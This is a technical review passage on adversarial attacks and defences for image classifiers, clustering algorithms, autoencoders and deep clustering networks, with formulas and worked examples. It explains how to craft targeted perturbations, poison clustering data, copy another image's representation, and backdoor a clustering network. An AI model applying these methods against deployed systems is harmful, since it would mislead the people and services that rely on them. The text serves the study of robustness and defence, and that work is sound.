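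These lengths also qualify the claim that larger images are easier to attack. Larger images need a smaller change per pixel, which is what matters if the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, but the larger Food-30 images would be harder to attack under a fixed L2 budget.

Some target classes were much harder to reach than others, but the researchers found no pair of classes for which the attack was practically impossible. Unreachable classes like those in the linear examples above therefore seem to be rare in trained image classifiers, or at least absent from the ones they tested.

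### What adversarial training changes

In adversarial training, the most widely used defence, the network learns from images that an attack has already altered:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the network with its current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. The attack in the formula is untargeted.

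Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and altered images. They compared this defence with two that clean up the input before it is classified, JPEG compression and a denoising network. The table shows the untargeted cost on Food-30 at 64×64 pixels, again in millionths.

| Network | No defence | JPEG | Denoising | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 316 |
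| MobileNet | 12.5 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 47.1 |
| EfficientNet | 11.5 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 39.0 |
| CLIP-based | 3.99 | 2.00 | 60.4 | 6.58 |

For ResNet-50, adversarial training raises the cost 23-fold, from a typical change of about 1 brightness level per pixel value to 4.5. The CLIP-based classifier, by contrast, gains little from adversarial training and much more from denoising, and JPEG compression makes it easier to attack. The paper reports the cost of targeted attacks only for the most robust networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training raises the cost of a chosen class by the same factor.

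There is indirect evidence that robust networks keep every class farther away. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them built to be robust. They started from random noise, picked a class, and followed the gradient until the network gave that class 90% probability. For networks with no robustness, the squared distance travelled was close to zero. For the most robust ones it reached about 600, more than the 512 expected between two random points in the cube of possible pixel values. Starting from real images gave slightly shorter distances but a similar ranking of networks.

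One explanation for this is the shape of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. In an undefended network, the region varies in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, so it comes close to any image. In the most robust networks, it varies in about 250 directions, while real images of a class vary in about 10. Input size, another proposed explanation, cannot account for differences between networks that take inputs of the same size.

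The evidence is a correlation, which the 90% threshold may exaggerate. Robust networks assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the correct class on test images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold is much stricter for them than for undefended networks. An ordinary targeted attack only requires the target class to have the highest probability.

Standard rankings don't show how much harder it is to force a chosen class than any wrong class. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, the newest from 2024. It records each model's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, and Salvatore and colleagues stress that the attack results are untargeted.

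*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) breaks down its results by true class and finds that cats and deer are the most vulnerable in CIFAR-10. That shows which images are easy to push out of their class, but not which class the model then assigns them. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) lists success by target class for a transfer attack. On one network, the success rate ranged from 14.6% for "road" to 95.3% for "bicycle".

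### Certificates for one target

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the class, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas running attacks can only show that a classifier fails. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two best methods for L2 budgets.

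A network is $L$-Lipschitz if its logits, taken together as a vector, never change by more than $L$ times the length of the perturbation. The gap between two logits then closes by at most $\sqrt2L$ per unit of length, so no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the class $y$. This is the usual form, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also bases on the gap to the strongest rival. To get a certificate against one target, we can replace the rival's logit with the target's.

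For the linear classifier with logits 3, 1 and −4 at (3, 1), $L$ is √3. The standard certificate is 2/√6 = 0.82, while the true distance to the nearest wrong class is 1.41. For class 3, the certificate is 7/√6 = 2.86 and the true distance is 3.13. An attacker who wants class 3 therefore needs a perturbation more than three times as large as the standard certificate, and proving this requires no retraining.

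*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that almost every standard network without attention layers is Lipschitz, and that computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network. Building accurate networks with a known constant and certificates large enough to be useful is harder. Among the methods without extra training data that *LipNeXt* (2026) compares, the best certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 distance of 108/255 (about 0.42). These figures count certificates that rule out every wrong class.

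Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the most frequent class. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, adapted its certificate to a single target $t$:

$$r_t=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(p_t)\right]$$

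Here $p_y$ and $p_t$ are the shares of noisy copies classified as $y$ and $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The standard certificate uses the runner-up's share in place of $p_t$, so its radius is never larger than the targeted one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the shares are 80% for the correct class, 15% for the runner-up and 1% for the target. The certified radius is then 0.47 against any wrong class and 0.79 against the target. In practice the method estimates the shares from a finite number of copies, so it uses cautious bounds for both, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

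With ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues could certify 22.3% of images from one error-prone class against any wrong class at an L2 radius of 0.5, and 50.4% against one chosen class. On Imagenette, an easier set of larger photographs, the shares were 64.6% and 88.5%. A classifier that looks weak by the usual measure may therefore protect much better against the one error that matters, such as labelling a malignant tumour benign.

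They also trained networks to prevent the chosen error, which raised the certified share on CIFAR-10 for one target from 50.4% to 92.4%. Misclassified images count as uncertified, so these networks must classify at least 92.4% of that class correctly, although their accuracy over all classes is only 67.3%. This suggests that the training works partly by enlarging the region of the protected class. If so, it may have made the opposite attack easier, in which other images are altered to pass as members of the protected class. A certificate for one pair of classes would not show this.

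## What changes when the data have no labels

To make a classifier $f$ output class $t$, an attacker relies on a loss that falls smoothly as $f$ gets closer to that output, and on $f$ staying fixed while the attacker alters the input. An untargeted attacker also uses the correct class $y$. Most clustering algorithms have no correct class, smooth loss or fixed function. The limit on the perturbation's length is the easiest part of the attack to reuse, because length doesn't depend on labels.

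### A wrong result without a right one

Without labels, no sample has a correct class, so a result can only be called wrong if it differs from the result without the attack. Biggio and colleagues redefine the three security violations accordingly. An integrity violation changes how the algorithm groups some chosen samples without changing the rest of the clustering much. An availability violation changes the whole clustering as much as possible, and a privacy violation extracts information about a system's users from the clusters. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) uses the same definitions.

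Without labels, the standard for judging an attack is the clustering of the unattacked data, however poor that clustering is. If k-means splits a natural group in half and the attacker's points happen to reunite it, the change counts as damage. In experiments, researchers can cluster labelled data and use the labels only to check the result, but people who use clustering because they have no labels can't do this.

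### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by the same three headings as for classifiers. The goal combines one of the three violations with a choice between attacking particular samples, which they call targeted, and attacking any samples. The attacker's knowledge has four parts:

- **The data.** The attacker may know all of the dataset, some of it, or only a surrogate dataset from the same source.
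- **The features** that the system computes from each sample.
- **The algorithm**, including any rule for cutting a tree of clusters into groups.
- **The parameters**, including the initialisation, such as the starting centroids in k-means.

An attacker who is unsure about any of these can assign probabilities to the possibilities and maximise the average score:

$$\max_{A'\in\Omega(A)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[g(A';\theta)\big]$$

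This problem has the same form as Biggio and Roli's problem for classifiers, but adds an average over θ. $A$ is the attacker's set of samples, $\Omega(A)$ contains the permitted alterations, $g$ is the score, and μ gives the probability that θ describes the system correctly. If the attacker has perfect knowledge, only one θ is possible and no average is needed.

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights doesn't need its training data, but a clustering algorithm computes its centroids from the data each time it runs, so the dataset is often the main secret. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017) assumes that every attacker knows the features, the algorithm and its settings, because developers often publish them. Its three levels of attacker knowledge differ only in how much of the data the attacker has, and an attacker at the highest level can reproduce the defender's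 clustering exactly.

A surrogate dataset can be enough to craft a poisoning attack. In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) made poisoned images from one sample of 1,600 pictures of boots and shirts. These images also degraded the clustering of a second sample of the same size.

Biggio and colleagues define the attacker's capability as adding a limited number of points. This fits malware collections, where people can submit programs but can't change those submitted by others. If the added samples must still work as malware, there is also a limit on how far each can move from its original version. Cinà and colleagues instead study an attacker who alters existing points, with limits on how many values change and how much any single value changes.

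### Is there a test phase?

Biggio and colleagues argue that clustering has no test phase in which a trained model classifies new data, so an attacker can influence the result only by changing the data to be clustered. This removes the usual distinction between evasion and poisoning, because altering a sample also alters the data from which the algorithm computes the clusters.

The argument holds for re-fitted learners but not for fixed ones. For example, a company can run k-means once, store the centroids and assign each later point to the nearest one. *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra, 2021) mentions this as a possible setting for test-time attacks but studies only attacks on the data being clustered.

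Clustering networks can also assign new inputs to clusters after training. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes a backdoor in such a network. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the network correctly grouped 88.4% of clean images from ten ImageNet classes, but only 73.3% of images with a trigger. These figures measure a loss of accuracy, not how often an image ended up in a cluster the attacker chose.

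K-means with stored centroids is a linear classifier. Assigning $x$ to the nearest centroid means picking the centroid $c$ with the highest logit $c\cdot x-\tfrac12\|c\|^2$, so the distance formula for linear classifiers applies. For the points 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11, with stored centroids at 2.33 and 10, the point at 4 has to move 2.17 to reach the border between the clusters at 6.17.

Running k-means again can shorten or lengthen the distance a point must move to change clusters. With starting centroids at 1 and 2, the point at 4 joins the upper cluster once it passes 4.9, a move of 0.9. To join the lower cluster, the point at 9 has to move 2.83 if the centroids are fixed but 3.78 if k-means runs again, because moving the point down also lowers the upper centroid and the border between the clusters.

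These numbers depend on the starting centroids. If the second run started from the old centroids, both distances would be the same as with fixed centroids. Biggio and colleagues note that this sensitivity makes it almost impossible to predict reliably how k-means will respond to a change in the data. For hierarchical clustering, they know of no formula that predicts the new result, so the attacker has to run the algorithm again or use a rule of thumb.

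Some algorithms are more predictable. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) studies convex clustering, which gives every point its own centre and penalises distances between centres. Points whose centres coincide form a cluster, and the solution is always unique. For four points at 0, 2, 10 and 14, the first two form one cluster and the last two form another. Zheng and Li show that the third point can lie anywhere between 8.8 and 22.67 without changing the clusters. This is similar to a certificate for a classifier, except that it assumes someone sets the penalty weight to suit the moved data. If the third point moves to −4, it joins the first two, and the fourth forms its own cluster.

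### How far apart are two clusterings?

We cannot measure this change by counting how many points have a new cluster number, because the numbers are arbitrary. Two runs of k-means may find the same groups but number them differently. For the same reason, "put this sample in cluster 2" is not a well-defined goal for an attack on a re-fitted learner, so the attacker has to identify the target cluster by its members.

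Biggio and colleagues avoid cluster numbers by comparing pairs of points. Let $Y$ be a table with a row for each point and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and 0 elsewhere. The product $YY^\top$ is the co-membership matrix, which has a 1 wherever two points share a cluster. The distance between two clusterings is

$$d(Y,Y')=\|YY^\top-Y'Y'^\top\|_F$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, {4}, the two matrices are

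$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Point 3 has joined points 1 and 2 and left point 4, so three pairs have changed. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so six entries differ and the distance is √6, or about 2.45. Swapping only the names of the two clusters swaps the columns of $Y$ but leaves $YY^\top$ unchanged, so the distance is 0.

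Zheng and Li calculate that, with only two clusters, moving $s$ of $n$ points from one to the other gives a squared distance of $2s(n-s)$, which stops growing once about half the points have moved. For example, starting from {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5}, moving one point gives 8, and moving either two or three gives 12. Zheng and Li conclude that the measure doesn't fully reflect the change, but it behaves this way because it ignores the clusters' names. After three points have moved, the clusters are {1} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, which we can also get by swapping the names and moving only two points.

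They also consider one minus the Rand index a reasonable measure, where the Rand index is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree. The squared distance equals $n(n-1)$ times this measure, so both rank clusterings of a given dataset in the same order.

### Adjusting for chance

Cinà and colleagues use a different measure, adjusted mutual information. Mutual information measures how much a point's cluster in one clustering reveals about its cluster in the other:

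$$I(U,V)=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log\frac{n\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of points that cluster $i$ of $U$ shares with cluster $j$ of $V$, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the sizes of those clusters. As *FastAMI* (2023) explains, this quantity tends to rise with the number of clusters. If an attack broke {1, 2}, {3, 4} into four single points, the mutual information would be log 2, the same as if nothing had changed. The adjusted version corrects for this:

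$$\text{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U,V)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\max\{H(U),H(V)\}-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

$\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average of $I$ over random regroupings with the same cluster sizes, and $H$ is the entropy, a clustering's mutual information with itself. The score is 1 for identical clusterings, even if their clusters have different names, and about 0 for clusterings that agree no more than expected by chance. The clustering with four single points scores 0.

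The change to {1, 2, 3}, {4} also scores 0, because every split of four points into three and one has the same mutual information with {1, 2}, {3, 4}. Larger clusters give a more informative score. If one point moves from one cluster of four to another, the adjusted mutual information is 0.49 and the co-membership distance is √14, or about 3.74.

*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) treats the choice between adjusted mutual information and the adjusted Rand index as an open problem. Cinà and colleagues chose adjusted mutual information because it copes with clusters of very different sizes, which an attack can easily create. Their results hardly differed when they ran the attack with each of the two adjusted measures and with the co-membership distance, but they tested this on only one dataset, which had two groups of equal size.

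### Away from the old clustering or towards a new one

Attacks on clustering can have two quite different objectives, and both use a distance such as $d$. Suppose $D$ is the original data, $C$ its clustering without the attack, and $f$ the clustering algorithm. An untargeted attacker solves

$$\max_{A'}\ d\big(C,\ f(D\cup A')|_D\big)$$

where $|_D$ means that only the original points count. A targeted attacker first writes down a target clustering $C^t$, which places the attacker's samples in the chosen clusters and leaves the original points grouped as in $C$. The attacker then solves

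$$\min_{A'}\ d\big(C^t,\ f(D\cup A')\big)$$

Biggio and colleagues call this second problem an obfuscation attack, and they tested it by hiding handwritten 3s among 6s.

Targeted and untargeted attackers can prefer different results. Suppose the original clustering is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and a targeted attacker wants point 3 to join {1, 2}, so the target is {1, 2, 3}, {4}. The target is √6 from the original clustering. An untargeted attacker would prefer {1, 3}, {2, 4}, which is √8 away. For the targeted attacker, that result is no better than leaving the data alone, since it and the original clustering are both √6 from the target.

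Papers don't always make clear whether an attack is targeted. Cinà and colleagues name a "victim" and a "target" cluster and push points from one towards the other. But their attack minimises the similarity between the old and new clusterings, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation, so any large change in the clustering counts as success. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) compares its method to a targeted attack on a classifier. The attacker alters one point so that as many points as possible end up in the target cluster, but doesn't choose which ones. Because the method considers only two clusters at a time, any point that changes cluster joins the target.

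Zheng and Li formulate the untargeted problem in two ways, which correspond to the budget and smallest-change forms for classifiers. The first maximises the change in the clustering within a perturbation budget, and the second finds the smallest perturbation that changes the clustering by a given amount. We can make the second targeted by requiring the new clustering to equal $C^t$.

Chhabra and colleagues have a different goal, which is to make clusters represent protected groups, such as ethnic groups, as unevenly as possible. They attack k-median, an algorithm that uses data points as cluster centres. They first search for the $k$ points that would make the least fair centres, which become the target of the attack, and then add copies of those points until the algorithm selects them. With enough copies, this must work if the algorithm finds the best centres, because any other choice would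 leave many copies far from their nearest centre. An attacker can therefore force any $k$ distinct data points to become the centres, whereas some linear classifiers have classes that no input can reach. However, the attack may need so many copies that someone notices.

The targeted objective has a weakness, because the distance gives large clusters more weight. Suppose the target cluster has two members and there are two other clusters of 100 points each. If the attacker's sample ends up alone and nothing else changes, two pairs are wrong and the distance to $C^t$ is 2. If the sample joins the target cluster but one unrelated point moves between the large clusters, 199 pairs are wrong and the distance is about 20. The failed attack therefore scores much better than the successful one. An attacker who cares mainly about the chosen sample should require it to join the target cluster and use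 the distance only to limit side effects.

### Searching without a gradient

In both problems, the distance changes in jumps, as a classifier's predicted class does, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Zheng and Li took one measurement from each of 100 iris flowers and shifted the values for five of them by the same amount. Shifts between −1.15 and 4.30 did not change the clusters. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster at once, including at least one whose value they had not shifted.

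On three datasets, Zheng and Li compared a standard solver that estimates slopes with trying shifts at regular intervals. Trying shifts always found a larger change. On data about wheat seeds, for example, it reached a squared distance of 5,750, against 4,752 for the solver. Trying shifts was practical because the attacker had only one number to choose.

Biggio and colleagues get a smoother objective by replacing the zeros and ones in $Y$ with probabilities. Their estimate of the probability that a point $x$ belongs to cluster $c$ simplifies to

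$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{x_j\in c}e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/h}}{\sum_{\text{all }j}e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/h}}$$

The constant $h$ determines how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance, and Biggio and colleagues set it to the average distance between points. (Their paper reverses the effects of very small and very large values of $h$.) In the k-means example, $h$ is 5.4. As the point at 4 moves to 4.8, its estimated probability of belonging to the upper cluster rises from 0.6% to 2.9%, so the attacker can tell the move was in the right direction even though k-means still assigns the point to the lower cluster. However, the estimate is based on an existing clustering and cannot show how the groups will change when the algorithm runs again.

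Cinà and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which randomly varies and combines earlier perturbations and needs only the clusters the system returns. To speed it up, they move each feature only in the direction from the victim cluster's centroid towards the target's. With this restriction, 110 runs of the clustering algorithm were enough for each attack.

Fixed neural networks don't have this problem, because an attacker with full access can compute gradients as they would for a classifier. In the 86 papers that Mohus and Li reviewed, most attacks on autoencoders use adversarial examples, while poisoning is used against most types of unsupervised learner. The table shows which parts of the classifier formulation are available for each learner.

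| Learner | Fixed or re-fitted | What replaces the target class | Is there a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Fixed after training | The features of a chosen input | Yes |
| Autoencoder | Fixed after training | A chosen reconstruction | Yes |
| Deep clustering network | Fixed after training | A chosen cluster | Yes, with access to the network |
| k-means with stored centroids | Fixed | The cluster of a chosen centroid | Yes, and the distance has a formula |
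| Anomaly detector | Either | The region that counts as normal | Depends on the detector |
| k-means, run again | Re-fitted | A target clustering | No |
| Hierarchical clustering | Re-fitted | A target clustering | No |
| DBSCAN | Re-fitted | A target clustering | No |
| Spectral clustering | Re-fitted | A target clustering | No, because the last step is k-means |

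## Attacks on encoders, autoencoders and deep clustering networks

Encoders, autoencoders and deep clustering networks stay fixed after training, so an attacker can use the gradient methods developed for classifiers and change only the target.

### Copying another image's representation

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, which other software can use to search, compare or group images. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attack the representation directly. They pick a guide image $g$ and look for a small perturbation that gives $x$ nearly the same representation as $g$:

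$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $\phi$ gives the numbers that the network computes at a chosen layer. This is the budget form of the classifier problem, with a distance in place of the loss for the target class. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out, the attacker needs a guide image and a layer but no target label. (Feature-collision poisoning lowers the same distance, but then plants the altered image in the training data.)

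In the feature-collision example, the toy encoder is $\phi(z) = z_1 + 20z_2$. Raising both coordinates of the point (1, 0) by 0.286 gives it the same representation as the guide (7, 0). Turning the point into the guide would mean raising its first coordinate by 6, about 20 times as much.

With a large enough perturbation budget, this problem always has an exact solution, because the guide image itself has the target representation. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extends the idea to any target vector the attacker chooses, but there may be no image with that representation.

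Sabour and colleagues ran the attack on networks trained to classify photographs. The table shows how much of the original distance between the two representations remained after attacks on CaffeNet, one of these networks. The budgets are in brightness levels out of 255, and the random networks have the same design as CaffeNet but were not trained.

| Layer | Weights | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 25 |
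|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer before the logits | Trained | 32% | 12% | 5% |
| Last layer before the logits | Random | 34% | 12% | 5% |
| Second convolutional layer | Trained | 79% | 66% | 45% |
| Second convolutional layer | Random | 89% | 78% | 58% |

A change of 10 levels is hard to see, yet it cuts the distance in the deep layer by almost 90%. The early layer is harder to manipulate, presumably because it still depends closely on the pixels.

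Software that relies on the representation would confuse the altered image with the guide. In 71% of 100 random pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among other images. CaffeNet's classifier assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95% of pairs and never to the original class, although the attack did not use classes. Other networks assigned it to the guide's class in 97% to 100% of pairs.

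Sabour and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on a class label produce images with unusual internal representations, not close to those of any natural image. A label attack only has to move the image across a class boundary, whereas copying a guide image's representation places it among real examples of the guide's class.

The results also count against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around $x$, the attack never removed more than about 20% of the distance. The attack's success on networks with random weights suggests that vulnerability depends more on a network's design than on what it has learned. That gives some reason to expect the attack to work on encoders trained without labels, although all the trained networks in these experiments used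 labels.

On handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the attack sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also failed at times on a network that had been retrained to recognise photographic styles. As with classifiers, the chosen result seldom transferred to other models. On average, another network misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class.

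### Three targets in an autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the input into a short latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) imagine two people who save bandwidth by exchanging only latent vectors. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, altered so that the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, such as a request to send the attacker money.

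The attacker can aim at three things:

- **The latent vector.** The attack brings the latent vector of $x + δ$ close to that of a target image, as Sabour and colleagues do with a hidden layer.
- **The reconstruction.** The attack compares the decoder's output with the target's reconstruction, so it has to run the decoder at every step.
- **A class.** The attacker trains a small classifier on the latent vectors and then uses any of the usual attacks on classifiers.

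Kos and colleagues tried all three. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried the first two at about the same time. They write the latent attack in the penalty form:

$$\min_\delta\ \Delta\big(z(x+\delta),\,z(g)\big)+C\,\|\delta\|$$

where $z$ is the latent vector and Δ measures the difference between two of them. For a plain autoencoder, Δ is the L2 distance. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number, and the decoder works from values drawn at random from these normal distributions. Tabacof and colleagues compare the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence for one latent number is

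$$\frac{(\mu_a-\mu_g)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A difference of 1 between the means adds 0.5 to the loss if σ is 1 but 50 if σ is 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on the latent numbers that the encoder specifies most precisely. Kos and colleagues instead use the L2 distance between the means.

The next table gives the average L2 distortion in Kos and colleagues' attacks and the time taken to make 1,000 altered images. They attacked a variational autoencoder that had learned to make sharper reconstructions using a second network, which is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

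| Target | MNIST, distortion | SVHN, distortion | MNIST, time | SVHN, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 s | 242 s |
| Reconstruction | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 s | 895 s |
| Class | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 s | 274 s |

Distortion alone is a poor basis for comparing the attacks, because they don't succeed equally often. On SVHN, the class attack has the lowest distortion, but Kos and colleagues found no setting at which it worked. On MNIST, it made the added classifier return the target class for every image, but many of the reconstructions didn't show the target digit. When the target was 4, most reconstructions looked like a 5. The classifier can assign high confidence to latent vectors unlike those of any real image, and the decoder can't turn such vectors into a plausible picture.

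Attacks that target the reconstruction have had mixed results. Tabacof and colleagues only blurred the output. Kos and colleagues found that the reconstruction attack worked as well as the latent attack on MNIST, but on SVHN it turned only about 5 of 100 images into convincing zeros, compared with about 85 for the latent attack. They conclude that the latent attack is consistently the best, but in their own experiments on photographs of faces, the reconstruction attack gave better results with a slightly smaller distortion (8.98 compared with 9.78).

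It's also less obvious what counts as success, because a reconstruction can look more or less like the target, whereas a classifier either returns the target class or doesn't. To judge many attacks automatically, Kos and colleagues encode each reconstruction again, classify the result, and count how often the attack produces any wrong digit and how often it produces the chosen one. A person still has to check whether the altered input already looks like the target. The decoder turned eleven of twelve altered house numbers into the target digit, 0, but two of the twelve inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either 0 or the original digit. In those four cases, the attack had partly changed what the picture shows.

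Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted version that moves the latent vector as far as possible from the original. It usually failed to produce a reasonable image, because that distance has no upper bound and the penalty on the size of δ was not enough to limit it. A fixed limit on the size of δ would have solved this problem. The targeted attack was easier to set up here, which is unusual.

### No sudden change in the output

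In their main experiment, Tabacof and colleagues tested how much distortion a good reconstruction of the target needs. They took 25 random pairs of original and target images from each dataset and ran the latent attack with 100 values of $C$. Each time, they measured how much the input had changed and how closely the reconstruction matched the target.

Tabacof and colleagues found that the reconstruction's similarity to the target rose almost linearly with the distortion of the input, until the latent vector matched the target's and further distortion brought no improvement. Imperceptible changes, which often fool a classifier, barely altered the reconstruction. For some pairs of input and target, tuning $C$ by hand gave a recognisable target from an input that still resembled the original. The researchers had hoped to find a point at which the output suddenly changes, and concluded that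 autoencoders are much harder to attack than classifiers.

Tabacof and colleagues then repeated the measurements on classifiers and found, like Carlini and Wagner, that the target's probability jumped suddenly while its logit rose roughly in proportion to the distortion. They concluded that turning logits into probabilities makes the attacker's task easier, but a classifier that compared logits directly would change its answer at the same point. The more important difference is that an attack on a classifier only has to give the target class the highest score, whereas an attack on an autoencoder has to get every part of the reconstruction right.

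This is consistent with Kos and colleagues' high success rates because they allowed fairly large changes. On MNIST, the latent attack's typical change per pixel was 0.105, about a tenth of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Tabacof and colleagues found variational autoencoders slightly more resistant than plain ones but don't explain why. It may be because a variational decoder learns from randomly shifted latent vectors, so it has to give similar reconstructions for similar vectors. However, the attacks used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for variational autoencoders and the L2 distance for plain ones, which might also account for a small difference. The randomness seems to offer little protection after training. Kos and colleagues normally decoded the mean, but their attack still generally worked when they decoded random samples instead.

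The dataset mattered more, as autoencoders for MNIST were much more resistant than those for SVHN. Tabacof and colleagues did not find this surprising, since larger and more complex models generally seem easier to attack. They used fully connected networks with 20 latent variables for MNIST and convolutional networks with 100 latent variables for SVHN, so the models differed as well as the images.

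### The distance to a stored centroid

For k-means with stored centroids, the attacker doesn't need to search at all. A point $x$ in the cluster with centroid $c_s$ is level with the target centroid $c_t$ on the flat border halfway between the two. Applying the distance formula for linear classifiers to the centroids gives

$$\frac{\|x-c_t\|_2^2-\|x-c_s\|_2^2}{2\,\|c_t-c_s\|_2}$$

With centroids at (1, 0) and (5, 0) and $x$ = (2, 1), the squared distances are 2 and 10, so the distance to the border is (10 − 2)/(2 × 4) = 1. Moving the point 1 unit to the right puts it on the border at (3, 1). For an L∞ budget, the L1 norm replaces the L2 norm in the denominator.

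With more than two centroids, the formula gives a lower bound, as it does for classifiers with several classes. Suppose a third centroid is at (4, 2). The point (3, 1) is closer to it than to either of the others, so the attack ends in the wrong cluster. The nearest point where no other centroid is closer than the target is (3, 0.25), which is equally far from all three centroids and 1.25 from the starting point.

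Unlike some classes of a linear classifier, every cluster with a stored centroid is reachable, because the centroid itself belongs to the cluster. This remains true under the usual limits on pixel values, since the average of valid images is also a valid image.

Omari, Kim and Montague (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means*, tested trained k-means models without using this formula. They divided MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, into 856 clusters each. They gave each cluster the label of most of its members and counted a test image as correct if it fell in a cluster with the right label. For their untargeted attack, they altered images to raise the loss of a neural network trained with labels to classify MNIST, then gave those images to k-means.

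Accuracy fell from 92% to 43% on MNIST and from 79% to 38% on Fashion-MNIST, although the surrogate network had not been trained on pictures of clothing. But the paper doesn't make clear what scale it uses for the budget of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget lets the attack turn an image into any other, so the results may be weak evidence about the effect of small changes.

To defend k-means, Omari and colleagues reran it 40 times, starting each run from the previous centroids, on data in which they had attacked half the images. They increased the attack budget each round. Afterwards, accuracy under attack was 80% on MNIST and 74% on Fashion-MNIST, while accuracy on clean images fell by only one or two points. The proportion of attacked images mattered. When they attacked all the training images in a single round, accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST images dropped to 17.5%.

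This improvement is easy to overrate because the test used the same kind of attack and surrogate network as the training. With 856 clusters, k-means may have formed some that consist mainly of altered images and still carry the right label. An attacker who knows the new centroids could use the formula to find the shortest distance into another cluster. The experiment doesn't show whether those distances had grown.

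### Deep clustering networks

A deep clustering network learns without labels to assign an image a probability for each of $k$ clusters. Each output keeps its meaning after training, so "cluster 2" is a well-defined target, which it is not in a learner that is re-fitted.

Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked six such networks. They use the network's original output as the reference. If $M(x)$ is the list of cluster probabilities for $x$, they solve

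$$\max_\delta\ \|M(x)-M(x+\delta)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

This attack is untargeted, but it favours the least likely cluster, because the largest possible change in the output always leads there. If the original probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an output that is certain of the second cluster is 1.07 away from them, and one that is certain of the third is 1.16 away. The iterative least-likely-class method does much the same to classifiers.

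Chhabra and colleagues mention that an attacker could choose the cluster by replacing $M(x)$ with a list that has a 1 for the target cluster and 0 elsewhere, then minimising the distance instead of maximising it. They didn't test this version.

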